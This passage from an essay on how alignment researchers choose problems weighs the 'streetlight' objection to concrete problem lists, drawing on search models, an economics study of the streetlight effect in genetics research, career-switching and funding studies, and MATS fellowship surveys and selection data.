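The man could also buy a torch. Suppose buying it takes as long as five looks and raises his chance of spotting the keys in the park from 5% to 25% per look. Without the torch, the best possible search takes about 20 looks on average. With it, the search takes the equivalent of about ten, including the time spent buying it. In research, a torch might be a new method or a set of test cases. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that good benchmarks make research goals tractable, and Redwood tried to do that for part of ELK with its tasks on sensor tampering. But those tasks cover only cases where researchers can write down the right answer.

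### What the two sides disagree about

In these terms, much of the argument is about *p*, the chance that the answer is in the lit area. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think *p* is very low for most current work. Wentworth does too, but as he acknowledged, his selection model does not show whether the easy problems are the right ones. Funders who reward visible results will fill the lit area with researchers whether *p* is 2% or 90%.

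One commenter on Wentworth's post thought he was far too confident that Bob's work on debate was useless. Theorists had described worst cases in which debate or the proposed solutions to ELK would fail, but they hadn't proved that all such methods must fail. The commenter would have given up on both directions if the objections had ruled out even a patchwork of partial solutions. A worst-case argument lowers the man's *p* without bringing it to zero, and he needs only 9% to start under the lamp. But nobody has a good way to estimate *p*, and researchers who enjoy working on the easier problems have a reason to guess high.

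The rule also requires the searcher to count a look as a failure if he finds a coin under the lamp instead of what he lost. Researchers may count an interesting result on a toy problem as a success because it can lead to a paper, a grant and a follow-up project. A field that treats every paper as encouragement never lowers its estimate of the chance that the answer is in the lit area, so it keeps searching there, which is streetlighting in the bad sense even if starting there was the right decision.

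There is some evidence that researchers do lower their estimates. Nanda's team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority when the autoencoders did worse than a simple probe, and Nanda abandoned toy networks as a research direction. But these were failures at tasks the researchers had set for themselves, and such failures are much easier to notice than a failure to bring alignment closer.

Theorists have more trouble than experimenters in telling whether they have found what they were looking for. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly check them against reality. Someone searching in the dark may walk past the keys, or pick up something else and be sure that the search is over. So there is a reason to search under the streetlight that has nothing to do with funding or cowardice, though searching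 there won't help if the keys are elsewhere.

How much time is left also matters. Benson-Tilsen conceded that a whole field of streetlighters would eventually solve alignment, even if all their computers disappeared. His objection was that they face a "cruel deadline".

A deadline doesn't automatically favour the dark, though. These are the man's chances of finding his keys, using the original figures, if he has only a limited number of looks:

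| Looks available | Only under the lamp | Only in the park | Following the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 8% | 15% |
| 12 | 20% | 37% | 47% |
| 40 | 20% | 70% | 86% |

If he has time for only two looks, he should take both under the lamp. Staying there becomes a serious mistake only when he has more time. So critics who expect powerful AI soon can't base their objection on the deadline alone. Their argument also requires either that *p* is very low in the light, or that searching the dark area takes a long run of connected work that someone has to begin early. Benson-Tilsen seems to believe both.

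Others who think the field is too slow want more of the same work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay that measures the problem in person-years of effort, places alignment somewhere between the steam engine and the Apollo programme in difficulty and guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done. Its author doesn't expect researchers working at the current rate to finish before superintelligent AI arrives, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, buying more time. The author had become less worried over the previous five years or so, mainly because of what language models turned out to be like and the progress made in aligning them. Benson-Tilsen would dispute the 10% to 20%, since he doesn't think progress on language models counts for much.

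### When the answer is not in one place

Research differs from the search for the keys in at least two ways. If the man finds nothing under the lamp, he learns only that the keys are probably elsewhere, but a researcher's failed search may still produce a tool or a better question. Alignment may also require many separate results, so one success might not end the search as finding the keys does.

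Partial results can add up even in very abstract work. One LessWrong commenter cited updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows whichever policy would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Philosophers and others had already worked on several well-defined puzzles about choice. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, a man is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is good at reading people will rescue him only if he will really pay once they reach town, when he no longer has any reason to. The commenter thought that such puzzles had helped by supplying a list of questions for the theory to answer. This supports the use of problem lists, although this particular list was for theorists.

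But the parts have to fit together. Wentworth thinks it is hard to design a part that will be useful in a bigger solution whose details nobody knows, and that people who defend their research as such a part have done none of the work needed to make it one.

If a plan needs all of its parts, the best order changes. *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical research agenda that solves alignment only if researchers solve problems A, B and C. If C turns out to be impossible, all the work on A is wasted. The danger is greatest when A gives quick feedback, because the researchers will feel that they are making progress the whole time. The post makes an exception for work on A that helps with C or shows how hard C is.

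A small calculation supports this. Suppose, ignoring B, that A and C would each take six months, and that researchers have a 90% chance of solving A and a 10% chance of solving C. If they start with A, they will probably succeed and go on to C, so they will take an average of 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4 months to find out whether the plan works. If they start with C, they will probably fail and can stop after six months, so the average is 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.6 months. In general, they should start with the part that has the highest chance of failure for the time it takes. The rule for finding keys is almost the reverse, because there one success is enough.

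A commenter pointed out that Jacob Steinhardt had made a similar argument in an essay on research as a series of decisions. Steinhardt co-wrote both the 2016 and 2021 lists, so someone can contribute to a list of concrete problems and still want people to face the riskiest part of a project early.

Other commenters defended starting with A. One said that clearing away the easy parts shows what remains, and that solving easier versions of the hard part gives people tools and intuition for the hard part itself. The same commenter added that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it, however much depends on the answer. Another would start with C only if the whole problem is solvable in principle, there is no way to get most of the benefit without C, and there is no easy way to check whether the solutions to A and B would work. This commenter thought these conditions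 were hardly ever all true at once.

The example was a company with a childcare booking app. It needs to balance supply and demand in each area, check that its providers have licences, and show every user a calendar that is always available and always correct. The calendar is the hard part, because no system can guarantee both while parts of the network are cut off from each other. A founder who insisted on solving the calendar problem first would never open the business, and in practice a calendar that is occasionally out of date is good enough.

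The post's author answered that a company can make some money by solving part of its problem, but an AI that is 90% aligned will still kill everyone. The commenter wasn't convinced, arguing that solutions to A and B might strengthen an imperfect solution to C or be useful in a different plan that doesn't need C.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also think partial progress counts. They argue that accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause, so researchers shouldn't have to show that their work directly fixes a particular failure. They measure reliability in "nines". A system that works safely with probability *r* has −log₁₀(1 − *r*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely, and no single result has to provide them all. This is a good description of how engineers made aircraft and chemical plants safer, but it fits alignment less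 well if one missing piece would let an AI defeat every other safeguard at once.

The commenter suspected that the main source of disagreement with the post's author was whether a single self-improving AI will end up in control of everything. People who expect that have good reason to treat C as a condition for everything else, and to worry about a field that keeps solving A. If power stays spread among many AI systems and people, imperfect solutions are worth much more, and beginners have much more reason to choose problems they can solve.

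## Evidence from other sciences on how researchers choose and keep topics

The search rule for the lost keys assumes a single searcher. When many people search and can see one another's results, the group can do badly even if everyone chooses sensibly. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, worked out how this can happen, then looked for it in a laboratory game and in 40 years of research on the genetics of disease. They didn't study problem lists, so applying their results to alignment requires several further assumptions.

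### A good project that hides a better one

Their model has a group of people and at most as many projects as people. Each project has a low, medium or high payoff. Everyone knows how common each kind is, but not which project is which. In the first of two periods, people choose projects in turn and can see earlier choices but not their payoffs. Then everyone learns the payoff of each project that anyone tried, and they choose again. Everyone who chooses a project receives its full payoff, and each person's total is the sum of their two payoffs.

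Suppose there are five people and five projects. Each project has a 60% chance of being low-value (worth 0), a 20% chance of being medium-value (worth 5) and a 20% chance of being high-value (worth 10). A project of unknown value is therefore worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 on average.

If nobody reveals anything, all the projects look the same, and people lose nothing by choosing different ones. The group therefore tries all five, and each person gets an average of 3 in the first period. The chance that at least one project is high is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, in which case everyone takes it in the second period. The chance that the best one is medium is 0.8⁵ − 0.6⁵, or about 25%. The average payoff in the second period is therefore about 7.97, which brings the total to about 10.97.

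Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is medium. Someone who tries an unknown project instead gives up a certain 5 for an average of 3, a loss of 2. There is a 20% chance that the unknown project is high, in which case they earn 5 more in the second period, so the average gain is 1. Since the loss is bigger than the gain, everyone takes the medium project, earns 5 twice, and finds nothing better.

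| Known at the start | What people do | Average total per person | Chance that the group finds a high project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Try all five | 10.97 | 67% |
| One low project | Try the other four | 10.30 | 59% |
| One medium project | All take it | 10 | 0% |
| One high project | All take it | 20 | Already known |

On average, then, people do better after learning that a project is worthless than after learning that one is fairly good.

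Everyone in this example judges their own interests correctly. The first person to explore would lose 1 overall, but each of the other four would gain 1 on average, because they could switch to a high project if the explorer found one. If the group could agree to send four people to the four unknown projects, the average total would be about 11.35, more than they get when they know nothing. The information does harm only because everyone leaves the exploring to somebody else, and a mentor or funder could turn it into a gain by assigning the projects.

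The trap also occurs only if the medium project's value falls within a certain range. With the other figures unchanged, people would explore anyway if the project were worth less than 4. If it were worth more than about 5.6, the group would be better off taking it than starting with no information.

Competition weakens the effect. If a project pays only the first three people who choose it, the other two have to look elsewhere, and the group's chance of finding a high project rises from zero to 36%. If it pays only one person, the other four explore everything else, and the chance is 59%.

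### Diamonds, rubies and topazes

In December 2024, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran the game online with 180 people, mostly students recruited through an economics laboratory in Vienna. Groups of five looked for gems in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. The gems' values varied; in some rounds a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Everyone played 20 rounds, and at the start of many rounds the screen showed what one mountain contained.

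The main results come from 480 rounds without competition. Groups that started with no information found a diamond in every round that had one, while groups shown a ruby at the start found one in 45.5% of such rounds. After adjusting for differences between sessions, the difference was 56 percentage points. Groups shown a ruby explored 45% of the hidden mountains, compared with 83% for groups with no information. They earned more than those groups in the first period but fell behind by a larger amount in the second, so their overall earnings were about 5% lower. Showing a topaz made no significant difference.

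The players were less cautious than the model predicts, since some left the ruby when none should have. The least risk-averse quarter were about 17 percentage points more likely than the others to try something else in the first period. Some people will apparently explore even when it isn't worthwhile, which is roughly what Gao assumed when he said that a few people do good work in any field.

Competition had the expected effect, although the evidence is weaker. When only three people could be paid for a mountain, showing a ruby made groups about 24 percentage points less likely to find a diamond, but this estimate comes from 90 rounds and is only borderline significant. When only one person could be paid, showing a ruby did not change how often groups found a diamond.

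### Genes for Tangier disease and 5,000 others

People with Tangier disease have extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and much later work focused on it. The disease is caused by mutations in a different gene, ABCA1, which nobody identified until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, produced only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, although the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

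To find out whether this was typical, Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They classed the top 10% of scores as breakthroughs, the next 30% as medium and the rest as low. Then they compared diseases whose best gene before 2000 was medium with those whose best was low.

According to the paper's abstract, diseases with a promising early gene were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough. Its introduction describes a sample of 3,864 diseases and an average delay of 2.8 years. The main results are smaller, and the estimates depend heavily on how well studied a disease has to be to count:

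| Diseases included | Number | Fall in chance of a breakthrough | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 publications | 5,641 | 4.3 points (not significant) | 0.9 years |
| At least 10 (main analysis) | 4,760 | 10.5 points | 1.7 years |
| More than 15 | 4,149 | 12.1 points | 2.1 years |
| More than 25 | 3,355 | 16.2 points | 2.8 years |

The headline figures match the strictest of these samples. The direction is the same in all four, but the main analysis gives about two-thirds of the 16-point figure.

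A disease might also lack a breakthrough because it has no strong gene to find. When Hoelzemann and colleagues looked only at diseases for which someone had found a strong gene by 2019, the delay fell to about 0.7 years and was no longer statistically significant. This restriction may understate the delay, because it excludes diseases whose strong gene is still undiscovered, where crowding may have done the most harm. Even in this smaller sample, researchers tried fewer new genes in the first few years. Across the wider sample, the number of new genes per paper fell by about 24% after a medium discovery, with no sign of a decline beforehand. The study therefore shows more clearly that a promising find narrows the search than how much the narrowing delays breakthroughs.

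Early finds aren't random either, because researchers choose which genes to study. Hoelzemann and colleagues tried to account for this by looking at which human genes have a counterpart in laboratory mice, as many do. These genes are cheaper to study, and scientists tend to reach them about 2.6 years earlier. Their value differs between diseases. Of the 27 candidates for Tangier disease with a mouse counterpart, seven were of medium value, compared with two of 23 for Gardner syndrome. Researchers studying a disease like Tangier are therefore more likely to find a gene of medium value early, because they start with the genes that are easy to study.

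In this comparison, an early medium find made a breakthrough 60 percentage points less likely and delayed it by about 16 years. These figures are bound to be larger because the comparison group includes diseases for which researchers had already found a strong gene before 2000. The method also assumes that the mix of mouse genes affects breakthroughs only through what people find early, which is doubtful because a disease with many medium genes among the convenient ones may have fewer strong genes. DisGeNET also gives extra points for evidence from rodents, which could make the comparison less reliable.

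Competition seemed to help, but less clearly than in the game. Among the diseases with the fewest scientists, an early medium find cut the chance of a breakthrough by 16.5 percentage points. Among those with the most, the chance fell by 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The estimated delays were almost the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 years, though the second figure is very uncertain.

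Hoelzemann and colleagues also checked a defence that alignment researchers often make, that work on a middling project helps elsewhere. They found that a gene that was medium for one disease was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to be a breakthrough for a related disease than a gene with no known link to one. For a gene that was already a breakthrough for a related disease, the difference was 23 points. But this comparison doesn't count new methods or general knowledge, which defenders of small projects usually have in mind.

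### What a problem list reveals

In the model, everyone learns what a project is worth. Nanda used ratings and stars to show beginners how hard or exciting a problem was, but nobody knew what the answers would be worth. If a list only makes projects of unknown value easier to try, people who work through it are exploring. A list of 200 problems could also spread them across a much wider range of topics than one famous result would.

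Critics could answer that beginners know roughly what a listed problem is worth to their own careers, because solving one can lead to a paper, a grant or a fellowship. In that case, a long list offers many projects of medium value. People might spread out among them, but they still wouldn't try unlisted problems, since that would mean giving up a likely paper for an unlikely breakthrough. Like Wentworth's selection model, this version of the argument is more about what funders reward than about lists.

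The streetlight effect also depends on researchers receiving only a small part of the value of a breakthrough. In the example, where the medium payoff is 5, people would start exploring if the high payoff were more than 12.5. Solving a bottleneck in alignment would be worth vastly more than that to the world, so people who cared mainly about the outcome would have good reason to explore. The effect would still influence those who respond mostly to their own career prospects, or who think their chance of a breakthrough is tiny.

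Other researchers also have to recognise a breakthrough. Everyone in the game can tell a diamond from a ruby, but Wentworth and Soares disagree about whether ELK deals with the hard part of alignment. If other researchers can't tell that an explorer has succeeded, they can't switch to the better project, and most of the benefit of exploring in the model disappears.

Crowding hardly matters for practice exercises, because a hundred beginners can all learn from taking apart the same sorting network. The model is more relevant to promising results that people want to build on. Sparse autoencoders fit it better than Nanda's list does, since their early successes were public and a great many researchers followed them up, but nobody has measured whether work on other methods suffered.

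A closer parallel to a list is Phaser, a program that biologists began using in 2003 to work out protein structures. It helped only with proteins closely related to ones whose structure was already known, so it made some problems easier without making them more valuable. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, describes Kim's finding that the number of solved structures in families with a known structure then rose by 7% relative to other families. There was also a relative increase in structures that never appeared in a journal or a patent citation, so some of the extra work probably went into less important proteins. This supports the steering argument, but the effect is modest, and a relative increase doesn't show that anyone gave up on a harder protein.

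AI may strengthen this pull. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study in which James Evans and colleagues analysed 41 million papers and found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Scientists who used the tools published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't. If alignment agents remain best at problems with a clear score, researchers who want to publish quickly will have another reason to choose those problems.

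### Whether people stay with their first topic

A poor first problem does much less damage if people soon move on. Studies of scientists' publications disagree about how often they do.

*Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (2017) measured how much scientists' topics changed between their earliest and latest papers, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (every original topic dropped). Most had changed little, and larger changes were exponentially rarer. RPI's summary of the research, *Analysis shows that scientists change their research interest in patterns* (2017), adds that the few who moved away did so gradually and tended to bring favourite topics with them.

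By contrast, *Explore with caution* (2019) compared physicists' first year of publishing with their last and found that most had moved into new topics, except among those who had started in the 2000s. One possible reason is that these younger researchers were still following their mentors and would change direction after their PhDs. If so, a beginner's first topic depends heavily on their supervisor, whose influence fades once beginners can choose for themselves. In alignment, the choice of mentor on a fellowship would then matter at least as much as the choice of list.

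In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) studied how 3,420 physicists moved between topics over their careers. Each physicist had published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals, and the researchers grouped each person's papers into topics by shared references. A typical physicist had about four main topics over a career. For half of the physicists, the three largest topics accounted for more than 70% of their papers. They switched topics least often early in their careers and most often around their twentieth year.

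Those who switched a lot in their first 12 years tended to publish less over their careers. After that, frequent switchers tended to publish more. At every stage they had fewer citations per paper, perhaps because they looked less like leaders in any one field. None of this proves that early switching hurts a career, since people may also switch because their work is going badly. And anybody with 50 papers has done well enough to stay in physics, so the sample says little about beginners who tried something hard and left. (The results were similar for physicists with at least 20 papers, but that is still a long way from a beginner.)

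Machine learning is a closer comparison. *Mapping Research Trajectories* (2022) found that a notable share of the researchers it studied changed focus early in their careers, as if still looking for an area that suited them. Others, particularly in image recognition, rarely moved to anything unrelated. This suggests that a first project in a neighbouring field often doesn't commit a researcher to that field, though the study doesn't show which researchers moved to more important work.

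However, the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work tends to have. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), by Ryan Hill, Dashun Wang and colleagues, found this by comparing millions of papers and patents with their authors' earlier work. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades. It also appeared when outside events, such as the covid pandemic, pushed people into new areas, so it does not arise only because struggling researchers are the ones who move.

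*Become a better you* (2021) seems to find the opposite. Among more than 14,000 physicists, those who had changed direction most were more likely to produce work with a greater impact than their earlier papers. The two findings may be compatible, because the pivot study measured the impact of each new piece of work, whereas the physics study compared periods of a person's career. The physics study would therefore count people who struggled at first and then established themselves as successes, and people whose move failed completely may not have published enough to be included. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) reviews similarly mixed results, with some studies linking topic switching to fewer citations and others to more.

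The pivot penalty gives critics of lists a way to explain why researchers stay on listed topics without assuming that they are flinching. Somebody who has spent three years on a listed topic may stay with it because their next paper on another topic would probably be worse, and they have a grant to renew. But this applies only if the first project was long enough to build expertise that they would lose by moving, and a two-week exercise builds very little.

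All these studies also measure the distance between topics, not their difficulty or importance. A researcher who spent 20 years going from sorting networks to the hardest questions in interpretability might appear to have hardly moved, while one who switched between easy problems in different fields would appear to have moved far. The publication data therefore can't be used to test the training argument.

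### Funders who allow for failure

In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that his funding would probably end if it failed. The project succeeded, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize.

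Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether more scientists would take such risks if failure had milder consequences. They compared NIH grants, which typically last three to five years and pay for specified projects, with appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder. The institute chooses people and lets them change projects. It usually appointed them for five years and gave anyone it dropped two more years of funding while they looked for another source. The first review was lenient. About 15% of scientists lost their appointments, and their achievements made little difference to who did. At the second review, 28% lost theirs, and achievement affected the decision.

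Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who mostly still depended on NIH grants. They left out people with no reasonable match and weighted the prize-winners to resemble the Howard Hughes group in earlier output, funding and other respects, then looked at how each group's work changed.

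The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and about 97% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their research topics changed more, with about 10% less overlap between the keywords of their earlier and later papers. The two groups produced about the same amount for the first few years, and the Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five.

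We would expect scientists who take bigger risks to have both more hits and more flops, as the Howard Hughes scientists did. That pattern is harder to explain if Howard Hughes merely picked the best scientists. But Howard Hughes also gave them a lot more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH scientists did. Azoulay and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the selectors were good at spotting people who were about to try something new.

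Newer research on tenure fits the same pattern. According to *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), American academics tend to do more novel work after getting tenure, and a smaller share of their work becomes highly cited. More than half take up a new line of research, though nearly all continue at least one old one. The study didn't include people who failed to get tenure, so some of the change could come with age. Still, these academics had spent years producing the visible results that tenure committees want, and many tried something riskier once their jobs were secure, which is some evidence against the training argument.

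Evidence on people who miss out on early funding also bears on Wentworth's selection model. Physics World describes a study of junior scientists who applied to the NIH between 1990 and 2005. It compared 703 who narrowly missed a grant with 656 who narrowly got one, two groups that had been indistinguishable beforehand. Lab Manager's *Science Proves That What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* quotes the study's lead author, Yang Wang, as saying that early failure made people more likely to leave, but that those who stayed did much better in the long run. Funders had therefore driven out some people who looked just as good on paper as the ones they kept. The success of those who stayed is encouraging, although it may be partly because less determined people had left.

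An alignment funder couldn't simply copy the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's approach with beginners. The institute looked for people who had already set up their own laboratories and published an important paper without their mentors. Its reviewers were eminent scientists who could give detailed advice, and within five years they could usually tell an interesting failure from a waste of time. A newcomer to alignment has no such record, and even experienced researchers disagree about what would count as progress on the vaguest problems. A funder could still offer longer grants and a lenient first review, but it would have to accept that it might see no benefit for four or five years, long after a five-month fellowship would have ended.

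## Evidence from the careers of new alignment researchers

Alignment is too young a field for career studies that cover decades, like those of physicists. Most of the evidence on what happens to new alignment researchers comes from training programmes that survey their own alumni.

If the streetlight objection is right, new researchers should mostly stay on the kind of problem they began with, and those who try harder problems should leave the field more often. If Nanda is right that concrete problems build skill, researchers should move to less well-defined problems as they gain experience. Testing these predictions requires knowing what each newcomer worked on first, what they work on now and whether they have left. None of the programmes below collected all of this, so their figures are only indirect evidence.

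### MATS alumni in 2024

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One was working on making AI more capable, as were two others who replied after MATS had compiled its figures. Since starting the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong.

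Only about a fifth of the alumni who replied had left alignment. But more than half of the alumni didn't reply. If none of them were still in alignment, the share still in the field would be 36% instead of 78%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true figure is probably below 78%. Those who didn't reply may well include people like Wentworth's Alice, who gives up on a hard problem and moves away.

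MATS asked people about their career plans and published nine of the answers. It didn't ask how well-scoped their projects were. It also chose which answers to publish, but going through all nine at least avoids picking only those that support one side.

Four of the nine had left technical research or might leave it. One worked on AI policy in the US government and another was considering governance. A third planned to finish a project, then decide between research and something less direct, such as making grants. The fourth had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that getting such a job would make much difference.

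Of the other five, one was a graduate student applying game theory and decision theory to AI safety. One was about to join Anthropic to study models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Another wanted to use interpretability to monitor how AI systems reason. A fourth had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quicker, more tractable ones, particularly those that other researchers could build on.

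Defenders of concrete work could cite the fifth person's plan. This person was trying to break neural networks down into parts, and hoped that success would let interpretability get started properly. Interpretability would then do the same for agent foundations (theoretical research on what agents, goals and beliefs are), and agent foundations would do the same for alignment. They had chosen a fairly concrete problem because they thought the conceptual work depended on it. Wentworth might answer that people who are flinching also say their work is a step towards something better.

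Two other alumni mentioned agent foundations. One was working on a version of it at MIRI. The other, who seems to have been at Christiano's ARC, thought that without MATS they would probably have spent some time on agent foundations, and also more time learning to code. Some alumni do end up in theory, but MATS didn't report what either of these two had worked on first, so they may have been theorists all along.

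### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, mostly from more recent cohorts. It had trained several hundred people by then, so evidently most didn't reply. Among the 106 whose results MATS broke down by cohort, about 64% had published something since the programme. The share was lower in the latest cohorts, which had had less time to publish.

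At least one column of the employment figures is probably wrong. Added up across cohorts, the figures imply that about 95% of the 106 worked at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab, meaning a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that builds the most capable models. At least 81 people would have to be in both groups. Some safety researchers do work at frontier labs, but the survey's summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort.

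MATS also asked how the programme had helped. This matters because the skill reply implies that people gain ability from their first projects, whereas the steering argument implies that they gain something to show. According to the summary, professional connections and a stronger résumé dominate the answers, and people named skills less often. In the table of results, skills come first:

| Benefit | Mentions |
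|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The summary makes more sense if résumés, connections and references count as one kind of benefit, since together they have 75 mentions. But people could name several benefits, so the same 30 or so alumni may account for most of those mentions. The 2024 survey had a similar result. Among alumni who had got past a first round of interviews, 49% said MATS had improved their skills and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise. Neither survey tested anyone's skills, but newcomers apparently gain both skills and credentials, which counts against the view that short projects provide only one or the other.

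### What MATS rewards when it chooses fellows

Wentworth's selection effect depends on what gatekeepers look for, and MATS is one of the biggest gatekeepers. The 2025 survey results are part of MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 short analyses of how the fellowship picks people, dated 10 May 2026. Whoever wrote it had access to MATS's application records and made recommendations for the next round, so they probably worked for MATS. Notes about "project memory" and automated tests suggest that they relied heavily on an AI coding agent, which might explain why the text and the tables sometimes disagree.

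The clearest result concerns a standard coding test. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' test scores with admission decisions and with mentors' later ratings of the fellows, in three successive cohorts. The scores predicted admission fairly well. A random applicant who got in had a higher score than a random applicant who didn't between 70% and 78% of the time. But among the fellows, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings (rank correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02).

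Coding skill may still be useful in research. Mentors rated only the people who got in, and those admitted with poor test scores probably had some other strength, which would hide a real link between coding and good research. Still, the test was a poor way to choose among people who were all good enough to be admitted, and MATS was already giving it less weight.

Other information from the applications did little better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used the coding test, education, self-reported experience and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together, these predictors explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The text gives the figure as less than 25%, which is wrong for two of the cohorts but may be closer to the truth. Each cohort had only 55 to 67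 people, and with about nine predictors, even random numbers would explain roughly 15% of the variation. A standard correction for this reduces the figures to about zero, 23% and 12%.

So people who have seen an application and a test score still know little about how the applicant will do. Funders in Wentworth's model face a similar problem and are unlikely to be much better at it.

MATS gives weight to visible results. Reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record were the most consistent predictor of later success, and the analysis recommends that MATS keep using them. One measure of success was whether fellows went on to publish, so visible results help people get a place, where they produce more of them. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation also helped.

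The MATS scoring formula for summer 2026 also favoured people who stayed near their earlier work. For empirical projects, research skills made up half of an applicant's score. MATS multiplied that half by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they applied for, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was distant. Someone from a distant field could therefore score at most 80%. This may be sensible, since the pivot penalty suggests that people who move far from their earlier work tend to do worse at first. But a beginner who has spent six months on a listed interpretability problem would get full credit for that experience from an interpretability mentor, while a physicist of the sort Wentworth wants to recruit might not.

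Mentors rated fellows on skill in the subject, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but not on whether they worked on a problem that mattered. Most of the variation in the four ratings comes from a single overall impression of the fellow.

### Applicants interested in theory

If gatekeepers prefer tidy empirical work, people who want to do theory should be less likely to get through. Applicants for summer 2026 chose one or more tracks at the start, and MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives numbers for each. They could choose several, so the tracks overlap:

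| Stage | All applicants | Chose Empirical | Chose Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 1,683 | 687 |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 638 | 229 |
| At least one mentor's team ranked them | 189 | 147 | 75 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 107 | 36 |

MATS's selection hardly changed the share of people who chose Theory, which was 31% among applicants and 29% among those who received offers. Mentors seem to have liked them, since they made up 40% of the people on mentors' lists. Their share then fell at the last step, perhaps because theory mentors had fewer places, but the analysis doesn't explain the drop.

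Most of the tilt towards empirical work was there before MATS rejected anyone. Three-quarters of applicants chose Empirical, as did 85% of those who received offers. If something steers newcomers towards empirical problems, it mainly affects what they apply for. Problem lists and reading courses might have this effect, but so might the jobs available or the mentors applicants expect MATS to have.

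We can't tell from these figures how many theorists MATS admitted. At least 17 of the 36 people in the Theory column who received offers had also chosen Empirical, and their offers may have come from empirical mentors. People interested in theory also don't necessarily want to do conceptual work. Someone proving theorems about how networks learn may have a more precise question than someone studying deception in language models.

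### A test of research taste

Nanda thinks choosing problems is the slowest research skill to learn. In 2026, MATS tried to measure a similar skill with a test in which applicants to some mentors read an imaginary scenario about nanobots and assessed a proposed line of research. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 applicants who took it.

Of the applicants in the top band, mentors ranked 47%, compared with 12% of those in the bottom band. The test predicted which applicants mentors would rank about as well as MATS's main score, which combines research, technical and soft skills. On either measure, a ranked applicant scored higher than an unranked one about 63% of the time. But the two scores were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03.

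Applicants with better technical records were no better at judging a research direction, which critics of problem lists could cite as a sign that technical practice doesn't produce taste. However, everyone who took the test had already passed a cut-off on the main score, and this usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Mentors could also take the test result into account, so what the test predicts is partly its own influence. MATS won't learn whether the test measures anything useful until it can compare the results with ratings of this cohort's work.

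MATS also flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools on the test. They averaged 64 points, the same as the top band, but mentors ranked only three of them. An AI system can apparently write answers that graders take as signs of good taste, so funders may soon find it as hard to judge applicants' taste from written work as it already is to judge their coding.

### Whether newcomers lack the background

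The 2024 MATS survey partly supports Wentworth's view that most newcomers fall short of the physics-postdoc level he thinks the hard problems require. Only 20% of the alumni who replied had a PhD in any subject, 40% had a master's degree and 40% had only a bachelor's. ARENA, a five-week London course in machine-learning skills for AI safety, had a similar intake at the start of 2026. It reported that seven of the 29 participants held or were working towards a doctorate, compared with 12 of 26 in the next intake, that summer. Their fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. By then, Wentworth's description fitted some programmes much better than others.

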